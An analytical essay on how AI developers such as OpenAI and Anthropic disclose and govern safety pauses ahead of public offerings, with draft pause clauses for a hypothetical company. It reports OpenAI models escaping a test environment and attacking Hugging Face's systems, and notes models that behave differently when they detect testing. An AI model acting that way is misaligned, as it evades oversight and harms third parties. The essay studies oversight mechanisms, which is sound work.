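The June draft is probably out of date. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A public filing would have to describe the incident as an actual event rather than a hypothetical risk. The June draft would also become public, so readers could see what OpenAI had told the SEC about such risks before the incident.

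### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 to explain how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI gave as a typical trigger a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

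OpenAI asks more of its investors than Google and Anthropic do in their filings. Google might pass up some gains and Anthropic may hold back a model, but OpenAI has promised to help a competitor win the market that its own shareholders are funding it to win.

OpenAI can also easily avoid the promise, because it judges whether another project is close enough to AGI and safe enough. A company that believes it is ahead never has to help anyone, and Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found in September that the promise was still on OpenAI's website but that the company had given little sign of how it now views the commitment. If the directors had privately abandoned it, a prospectus that presented the Charter as the company's guiding principles would be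 a half-truth.

### When OpenAI's own rules require a halt

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It also requires the company to stop developing a model once the model reaches "critical" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research. The April 2025 version contained no safeguards for critical models, because OpenAI intended to write them before any model reached that level.

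In the summer of 2026, OpenAI made a preliminary finding that Astra, a model then in development, might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused some training and testing. On August 18 it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had designated Astra as critical by September but still had not updated the framework. It has since released models under the Astra name. The policy slowed the company down, but OpenAI decided during the pause what would count as safe enough to resume.

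OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and a European code of practice. California can penalize the company for breaking this framework, but the coalition found that it leaves out the rule about halting development and mostly covers models released to the public. Investors reading about OpenAI's "safety framework" would need to know which of the two documents the company meant.

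### What OpenAI agreed with Delaware and California

OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm in 2019. In 2024 the company proposed to free that arm from the nonprofit's oversight. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October, and she and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. A year later the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, still under the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI made about 20 commitments, and in return both attorneys general agreed not to object.

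The most unusual commitment limits what directors may consider on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its mission against stockholders' financial interests, but under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's corporate charter must require its directors to consider "only the Mission" on these issues. If Larkfield had such a clause, its directors could not lawfully keep selling the solvent for the sake of profit.

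Much depends on which decisions count as safety issues. The term includes everything that members of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee decide in that role, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what else it covers. A board deciding whether to launch a model in March or June might treat the choice as a scheduling matter and therefore consider revenue.

The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own thresholds would allow the release. Its power to stop training is less certain. The agreement gives the committee oversight of model development and an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, but the details are in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published.

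The committee's chairman, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested model delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a written commitment constrained a company, because someone outside management had the authority to delay a product and described using it under oath. The evidence would be stronger if Kolter had said how long the delays lasted or what they cost.

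### One board watching another

The foundation appoints all of the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trust fills only three of seven seats by itself. The foundation can also remove directors, but the California agreement describes only the power to appoint as "sole", so other stockholders could have a say in removals.

The two boards have nearly the same members, which weakens the foundation's oversight of the company. Kolter is barred from the company's board, though he can attend its meetings. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. It had not done so by September, and the two directors it added in July had joined both boards. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its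 values on the business. Kolter's testimony is a partial answer to that criticism. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the foundation at the same trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part that "ensures safety". The coalition found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

The Hugging Face incident is the best test so far of this oversight. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible.

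Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. The suspicion is fair but hard to prove, because people can misjudge a danger without thinking about money, and the duty binds directors, not the engineers who ran the tests. It would help to know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

### A promise with a public enforcer

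Two public officials can enforce OpenAI's commitments, whereas no one has the job of enforcing a founder letter. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state and can take disputes under the agreement to a San Francisco court. OpenAI can't end that agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

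| | Google's founder letter | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's safety terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over the company | None | Elects three of seven directors | Foundation appoints every director; its committee can halt releases |
| Who can enforce it | Nobody, unless it was false when made | Trustees, the company, the founders' entity, very large stockholders | Two attorneys general, and the foundation itself |
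| Main weakness | The founders can change their minds | One seat short of a majority | Nearly the same people on both boards |

OpenAI must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before the foundation consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, or the loss of its sole right to appoint directors. The attorney general cannot veto these changes but would have time to challenge them in court.

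Public enforcement has its own problems. The attorneys general depend on OpenAI for much of their information, and they have other priorities. The California agreement opens with praise for the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first term keeps the headquarters there. A later attorney general could also agree to end it. Users and future stockholders have no rights under the agreement, because it binds only the two parties.

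Investors in an IPO would have a narrower role. If OpenAI misdescribed the committee's power in its registration statement, buyers who lost money could sue under Section 11, but they could not make the committee use that power. They would also need to know whether the arrangement would last, because the foundation has its special rights only while it holds Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's nonvoting shares of the same name), and its board can give that stock up. The coalition has asked OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the committee's contract would survive a public offering.

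### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever and donated $38 million. In August 2024 he sued in federal court in California to enforce its original mission, alleging that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a nonprofit into a business. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

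Musk had a better claim than a stockholder quoting a founder letter, because he had given money to a charity for a stated purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case go to trial, and the jury saw a journal in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

But Musk had only three years to sue after the alleged breach. OpenAI argued that he had sued too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and it had created its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on investors' profits.

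On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026). *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the result substantive rather than technical, saying Musk had held back his claims to use against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that nobody had ruled on the alleged breach. Musk said he would appeal.

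Molo is right that the case leaves open whether a donor can hold OpenAI to its founding mission. But it does show that suing is difficult in practice when a company moves away from its mission in small steps. Someone who sues at the first step may have little harm to show, but waiting until the change is obvious may be too late. Attorneys general are better placed because they can watch a company continuously, and California's has ten years to bring such a suit. Both attorneys general had reviewed and accepted the restructuring before Musk's trial began.

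### Safety or convenience?

Altman told Fortune he was happy to delay the offering to do what safety required. He also defended OpenAI's complicated structure, saying the company must be free to make choices its mission requires, even if they may not benefit its business or shareholders. If he meant this, OpenAI put safety ahead of a very large sum. It also let Anthropic reach public investors first.

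The order of events favors a less flattering explanation. OpenAI was already leaning toward 2027 in June for market reasons, and Friar gave the same target in August, so in September Altman gave up only the chance of listing earlier than expected. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that markets weren't the cause, but safety and price are hard to separate here. OpenAI's models had just hacked another business, and in an IPO the company would have had to explain that to investors, under threat of Section 11 liability, while asking them for a record valuation. Private investors value OpenAI at $852 billion, so it can probably afford to wait.

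Delaying a share sale also does not by itself make a model safer, and OpenAI had restarted its largest training run two weeks before the interview. Staying private might help if public stockholders would have pushed the company to hurry, but the directors' duty to consider only the mission is supposed to protect them from that pressure. Either Altman doubts that the protection would hold after a listing, or he had other reasons to wait.

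The slower training in August and the committee's two delays are therefore better evidence than the postponed offering that OpenAI can put safety before money, though nobody has published what they cost. The postponement could still become more persuasive. Anthropic's November sale showed that public investors would pay a high price for an AI developer. If OpenAI needs capital in 2027 and still holds off while that market is open, it will be harder to argue that the delay was merely convenient.

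## What pause language would have to say

A company may mention pausing in its prospectus to inform investors, so that buyers of its shares can't later claim they weren't warned. It may want to protect the directors who order the pause, or to bind itself to pause even when its managers would rather carry on.

A risk factor is a good way to inform investors. It also helps directors somewhat, since they can point angry stockholders to a warning that every buyer received. But directors get most of their protection from the business judgment rule and, at a public benefit corporation, from the balancing statute. Both apply whether or not the prospectus mentioned a pause. A risk factor can't bind the company to pause, because a warning that it "may" pause stays accurate even if the company never does.

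A company that wants to bind itself has to do so outside the prospectus, such as in its charter or a contract, and then describe the arrangement in the prospectus. Buyers can sue under Section 11 if that description was false on the effective date.

Calder, a hypothetical AI developer, has adopted a written pause policy and is about to go public. It attaches the policy to its registration statement and summarizes it in short clauses. Where possible, the summary describes what the policy already requires, because readers can check that against the policy.

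### What stops

> Under our policy, we may pause the training of a new model, further training of a model we have already released, the use of a model inside the company, or its release to customers. We would normally keep selling the models customers already use.

Some of these activities would cost much more to stop than others. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Halting training would therefore have affected most of its computing but none of its current sales.

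Internal use is the easiest activity to leave out of pause language. A developer that only withheld a model from customers could still use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. The reference to further training stops Calder from avoiding a pause by calling its next model an update to the last one.

### The trigger and who measures it

A weak version of the trigger clause might read:

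> We may pause development if we determine that a model presents unacceptable risks.

A strong version might read:

> Our policy requires a pause if a model breaks out of a sealed test environment in two or more of 100 attempts, or if our outside evaluator reports in writing that it cannot rule out such behavior. The evaluator designs and runs the test. It has the same access as our research staff, may publish its findings, and serves a three-year term that we cannot end early.

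Under the weak clause, Calder decides what counts as a risk, how much is unacceptable, and whether to do anything about it. The strong clause takes most of those decisions away from Calder. Its numbers are only examples, and a real developer would need several tests for different dangers. The evaluator's written judgment is needed as well as the count, because a model might recognize the test and behave well in all 100 attempts. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, notes that Anthropic warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected they were being tested.

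Anthropic had to apply a threshold of its own during its offering. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" as, roughly, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI improvement. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Eight days later, it filed another amendment stating that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before filing that amendment, Anthropic had written in the technical report on its newest model that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment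 is uncertain."

Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic also deserves some credit for announcing an unwelcome result eight days before it priced its shares. But an outsider would have struggled to predict the date or check the decision. On November 5, an independent monitoring group estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This is at most partial confirmation, because extra staff and computing power could explain part of the increase. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, so a trigger that depends on what AI caused will always leave the developer a lot of discretion.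 Counting escapes is cruder, but two people watching the same test should get the same number.

Investors also need to know what happens when a developer reaches its threshold. According to Rijo, reaching it at Anthropic triggers extra safety rules, which may be sensible but are not a pause.

### Who decides, and how a pause ends

> Our chief safety officer and the board's safety committee can each start a pause without the other's consent. Only the committee can end one or allow an exception, and neither the chief executive nor the full board can overrule it. The committee's three members own no shares in the company, and only our trustees can remove them. The committee must publish its reasons for any exception before the work resumes.

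Sharma recommends much of this. He says every company should specify who can impose a pause, what must change before work restarts and who can authorize an override, with the reasons recorded beforehand. Otherwise a chief executive can release the model before explaining why.

Calder's statement that the full board cannot overrule the committee would be true only if the company's charter took that power away from the board. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can usually replace a committee's members or abolish the committee. A lawyer checking this clause would therefore have to look for the charter provision behind it, and might find that there isn't one.

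Real companies are less clear about who has the final say. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from Anthropic's prospectus who would make the final decision on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic's scaling policy names the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it is a separate document, and the company can revise it. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether they are good enough, though the foundation's safety committee can step in.

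Formal authority may also fail when a board tries to use it. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, but he was back as chief executive within four days, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, so the episode didn't test a safety pause. But a committee that halted a profitable model might face the same opposition from employees whose savings are in company stock and investors who want the model released.

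> A pause lasts until the evaluator confirms in writing that the model passes the test it failed, unless the committee shortens the pause because of a competitor's release. The committee reviews each pause every 30 days and publishes its conditions for resuming, but no pause ends merely because time has passed.

Investors would prefer a maximum length, because they could work out the most a pause might cost them. But with a fixed end date, managers could wait it out without making the model any safer. Monthly reviews at least show investors whether the company is making progress. The evaluator's confirmation also prevents Calder from doing what OpenAI did in August 2026, when it wrote new safeguards during a pause and decided for itself that they were sufficient.

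### What a pause would cost

> If we delayed our next model by 90 days, we estimate that revenue in the following quarter would be $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion lower. We would still owe about $4 billion that quarter for computing capacity. A pause would not put us in default on our loans, but our lenders could demand repayment if annual revenue fell by more than 20%. We would keep paying our staff, and no executive's bonus depends on a release date.

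Calder's lawyers would probably object most to this clause, because the statutory safe harbor for forecasts doesn't cover an initial offering. Calder can reduce the legal risk by presenting the estimate as a calculation and printing its assumptions beside it. Public companies already do this for interest rates and currencies, telling investors what a given change would cost without predicting the change.

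Sharma's second recommendation is that the finance chief work out the cost of a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. The calculation should cover computing bills, obligations to customers, cash, financial guidance and pay. The 90-day figure is only a stress test to show whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. Otherwise, the board will first see the cost when the model is ready and sales staff have promised it to customers.

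Anthropic's contracts make the calculation important. Kahn reports that the company must pay for much of its cloud computing however little it uses, while many of its customers can cut back or leave at short notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the following quarter. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its computing commitments. It also told them in the same filing that it might hold a model back. A reader would want to know which it would put first if the two conflicted.

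Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the amended filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when growth slowed to 47% over the previous quarter. The illustration below starts from those figures. It is not a forecast, and its two assumptions are invented: a delayed model cuts the next quarter's growth to 10%, and the company pays its $895 billion of commitments evenly over ten years.

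| Illustration: the next quarter ($ billion) | Growth of 47% | Growth of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| Computing and other commitments | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| Left for everything else | 2.6 | −3.7 |

The slower quarter brings in $6.3 billion less, but the commitments don't shrink. Revenue that would have slightly exceeded them now doesn't cover them, even before Anthropic pays its staff. Even if growth returned to 47% immediately after the pause, revenue in every later quarter would be about 25% lower than without the pause.

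The even schedule exaggerates the immediate problem. Anthropic's total operating costs were about $17.5 billion in the third quarter, so it can't yet have been paying $22 billion a quarter for commitments. Rijo says the commitments run over about two decades, and an even spread over 20 years would be $11 billion a quarter. If the payments increase over time, a pause in 2029 could be much harder to afford than one in 2026. The total may also be too low, because it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

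Anthropic could still easily pay for a short pause. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion when it filed. The offering then raised $81.3 billion, all but about $2 billion of it for the company, and a private stock sale raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A shortfall of $3.7 billion is less than 2% of the total. Stockholders might lose far more than that through the share price, but a three-month pause would not cause the company to run out of money.

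### Rivals, notice and later changes

> Our policy requires a pause whether or not competitors pause. If the evaluator finds that a competitor has released a model with the same dangerous ability, the committee may shorten the pause and must publish the finding.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has called for a delay only if the risk is serious and Anthropic is ahead of the field. According to the newsletter Memorandum, independent evaluators considered this "dual condition" much harder to trigger than the original pledge. A strong competitor can therefore keep Anthropic's duty to pause from arising, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead. At Calder, a competitor can only shorten a pause that has already begun, and someone other than Calder makes the comparison.

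> We will announce the start and end of every pause in a filing with the SEC within four business days. We will do the same if a model meets the trigger and the committee allows an exception. We may withhold technical details that would help an attacker. Directors and employees who know of an unannounced pause cannot trade our shares.

The SEC usually gives companies four business days to report major events, but a pause is not on its list of events that always require a report. Without this clause, Calder would decide each time whether the news was important enough to report. Announcing exceptions is the most useful part for investors, because a company that ignores its own trigger would rather keep quiet, while one that pauses has good reasons to publicize its caution, as Dario Amodei did in his essay of November 30.

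> We can weaken this policy only with the committee's consent and after 60 days' public notice. A change does not apply to a model already in training. We will keep every earlier version on our website, along with the date of each change and the reasons for it.

Anthropic already does some of this for its less binding safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page keeps the text of goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method for finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match the combined results of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The page records the deadline of January 1, 2027, Anthropic's "moderate confidence" of meeting it, and the completion date of October 6. The archive doesn't stop Anthropic from dropping a goal, which is why Calder's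 clause also requires consent and a delay.

### How the draft holds up

A simple test for vagueness is to ask what evidence would prove a clause false. Almost nothing could disprove the weak trigger except proof that Calder had already decided never to pause, and a court would probably treat the trigger as puffery. The strong trigger contains several facts a buyer could check, such as the evaluator's access and the length of its contract. It is still somewhat vague, because a manager might argue that a model that got halfway out of its test environment hadn't broken out. The attached policy would therefore have to define breaking out.

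The draft does worse on hypothetical wording. Calder says what would happen if a model met the trigger, but not whether one ever has. If a model met it last spring and Calder kept training, the clauses would mislead investors in much the same way as Alphabet's and Facebook's warnings. Calder should add its record, for example that it has paused twice, for 19 and 41 days, and once allowed an exception instead.

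Gadinis reports that Anthropic's prospectus opens with a letter in which the founders say they held back their most capable model until they had built satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors." This is a claim about the past, so it is either true or false, and Section 11 covers it if it was still in the registration statement on the effective date. Investors can probably learn more about Anthropic's willingness to pause from this claim than from statements about what the company may do.

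Calder's wording can do little about a later reversal, because changing a policy after the offering doesn't make an honest description of it false. Anthropic made its original pledge to pause in 2023, when it was worth around $4 billion, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, the month it raised money at a valuation of $380 billion. The article argues that nobody had to lie or act in bad faith, because competition had turned the promise into a liability. The pledge did become far more expensive to keep as the company grew, and the same would happen to Calder's. The 60-day notice would give employees, customers and reporters time to object, but unless the charter protects the amendment clause, the board could repeal that clause too.

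Companies may still fear that precise language invites lawsuits. Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", Chakravorti notes. But when investors sue, precision mostly helps a company that follows its policy. Courts want a warning to match the loss that investors complain about, and Calder would already have told stockholders the trigger, procedure and likely cost of a pause. Calder can also limit its exposure by describing procedures rather than results. "The evaluator tests every model before release" is easier to verify, and to keep true, than "our models cannot escape."

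A precise trigger is risky mainly for a company that ignores it. If Calder released a model that had failed the test and someone was hurt, the clause would be evidence against Calder. Directors who expect to follow the policy should be able to accept that risk. If a board refuses to publish a trigger for this reason, its members may not be sure they would follow it.

### Devices that bind more than words

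| Device | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charter provision | A court can block a decision that violates it | Whoever has enough votes can repeal it |
| Trustee veto | People with no shares can refuse before the work goes ahead | Depends on the trustees' judgment and information |
| Outside evaluator | Someone other than the company measures the danger | Can report a danger but not stop the work |
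| Lender and supplier waivers | The company can afford to wait | They don't require it to wait |
| Regulatory order | Rivals have to comply too | Governments may act late or for political reasons |

Calder could write into its charter that it will not train or release a model while the evaluator's adverse finding stands. A stockholder could then ask a court to stop the directors from going ahead. The number of escapes should stay in the policy, because a test designed for today's models may be useless in two years and a charter is slow to amend. Repealing the provision should also require the trustees' consent. Otherwise, a founder with a majority of the votes could remove it as easily as Google's founders could have removed a ban on weapons work.

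A veto works faster than the power to elect directors. Anthropic's trustees act mainly through the board members they choose, and a company can release a model in less time than it takes to replace a director. Anthropic needs its trustees' explicit approval in only one type of case. Calder could require its trustees' approval for every exception, which would make the choice of trustees matter even more. Frazier called Anthropic's arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the company's founders helped select the first trustees.

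The safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can already halt a release. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a director who attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Most of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor at Loyola Law School, considers the present terms stronger than earlier proposals, but said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

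Trustees and committees can act only on what they know, and Gadinis considers this the weak point at Anthropic. He calls it "corporate ordering" when a company governs itself on a disputed question before the law addresses it. The company has to choose its own rules, apply them openly to real decisions, and monitor how well it did, including by reporting its failures. Gadinis thinks Anthropic has done well at making rules, because it published the first scaling policy and two rivals adopted similar ones within months. He also thinks Anthropic has explained its decisions clearly, as when it withheld its Mythos model in the spring of 2026 and then released it selectively.

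Monitoring is harder because people who discover a failure are tempted to hide it. Gadinis cites fifty years of corporate scandals, from the insurer Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, in which insiders knew well before anyone outside. At Anthropic even insiders may not know, since the company told investors that it does not monitor all uses of its models and may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. It is working to develop an outside evaluator, which Gadinis treats as a response to this problem. His argument usefully corrects the usual debate about voting shares, because a board that is free to order a pause without worrying about the stock price still won't do so if nobody tells it about the danger.

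An evaluator needs more than a good reputation to solve this. It has to see how the company uses its models internally, be free to publish without the company's approval, and not depend on the goodwill of managers who might decline to renew its contract. Calder's three-year term reduces that dependence, but an evaluator in the last months of its term might still hesitate to report bad news.

Waivers from lenders and suppliers have received much less attention. Calder could negotiate loans that relax their revenue requirements during a pause, and computing contracts that let it postpone payments or rent out unused capacity. In late 2026 the right to rent out capacity might have been worth more than a postponement. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation that computing under short-term commitments cost it "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. While that remains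 true, a developer with idle long-term capacity might profit by subletting it. But the tenants could be competitors, who would use the capacity to catch up. Several of Anthropic's suppliers, including Alphabet and SpaceX, also develop AI.

Calder could also use contracts to punish a violation. Sharma suggests that companies buying AI negotiate for notice when promised protections change and, where possible, for the right to end the contract. If large customers could leave whenever Calder overrode its committee, managers would have a commercial reason to respect the committee's decisions. Unlike a stockholder with a balancing claim, a customer wouldn't have to go to court.

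A regulatory order is the only device on the list that a company can't amend and that also applies to its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Amodei would give the government power to block risky training. But the same government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused the Pentagon's terms, so an agency that could stop a training run for safety might also threaten to stop one for other reasons. A law would need a published standard and a quick route to court.

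### Binding one company alone

The main objection to the stronger devices is that if only one company is bound, it may simply fall behind its competitors. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this reason for ending the 2023 pledge when he told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

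A binding commitment makes this problem worse than an ordinary promise would. Managers can drop a policy when they see that the pause is doing no good, but a charter provision may force them to keep waiting. A badly designed trigger could also stop a harmless model. Investors would notice both dangers and might charge Calder more for capital than they charge its rivals.

But a company that is free to drop a commitment when rivals speed up can also drop it when it becomes expensive, and outsiders can't tell which reason it acted on. Calder could answer part of this objection by setting different terms for short and long pauses. It could accept an unconditional duty to wait up to 90 days when a model fails the test, since it could withstand a delay that short and would seldom lose its position. Beyond 90 days, the duty would continue only if named competitors had accepted an equivalent one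 or a regulator had ordered everyone to stop. Meta used a similar condition in its settlement with the states, where 30% of the money depended on what YouTube and TikTok did.

Under this condition, competitors that expected to gain from Calder's pause would have little reason to join. They might join if they feared the same accident, or if customers and insurers began asking for the commitment. Even if nobody joined, Calder's investors would know the minimum delay they had agreed to finance, and its safety staff would have three months in which nobody could order them to finish early.
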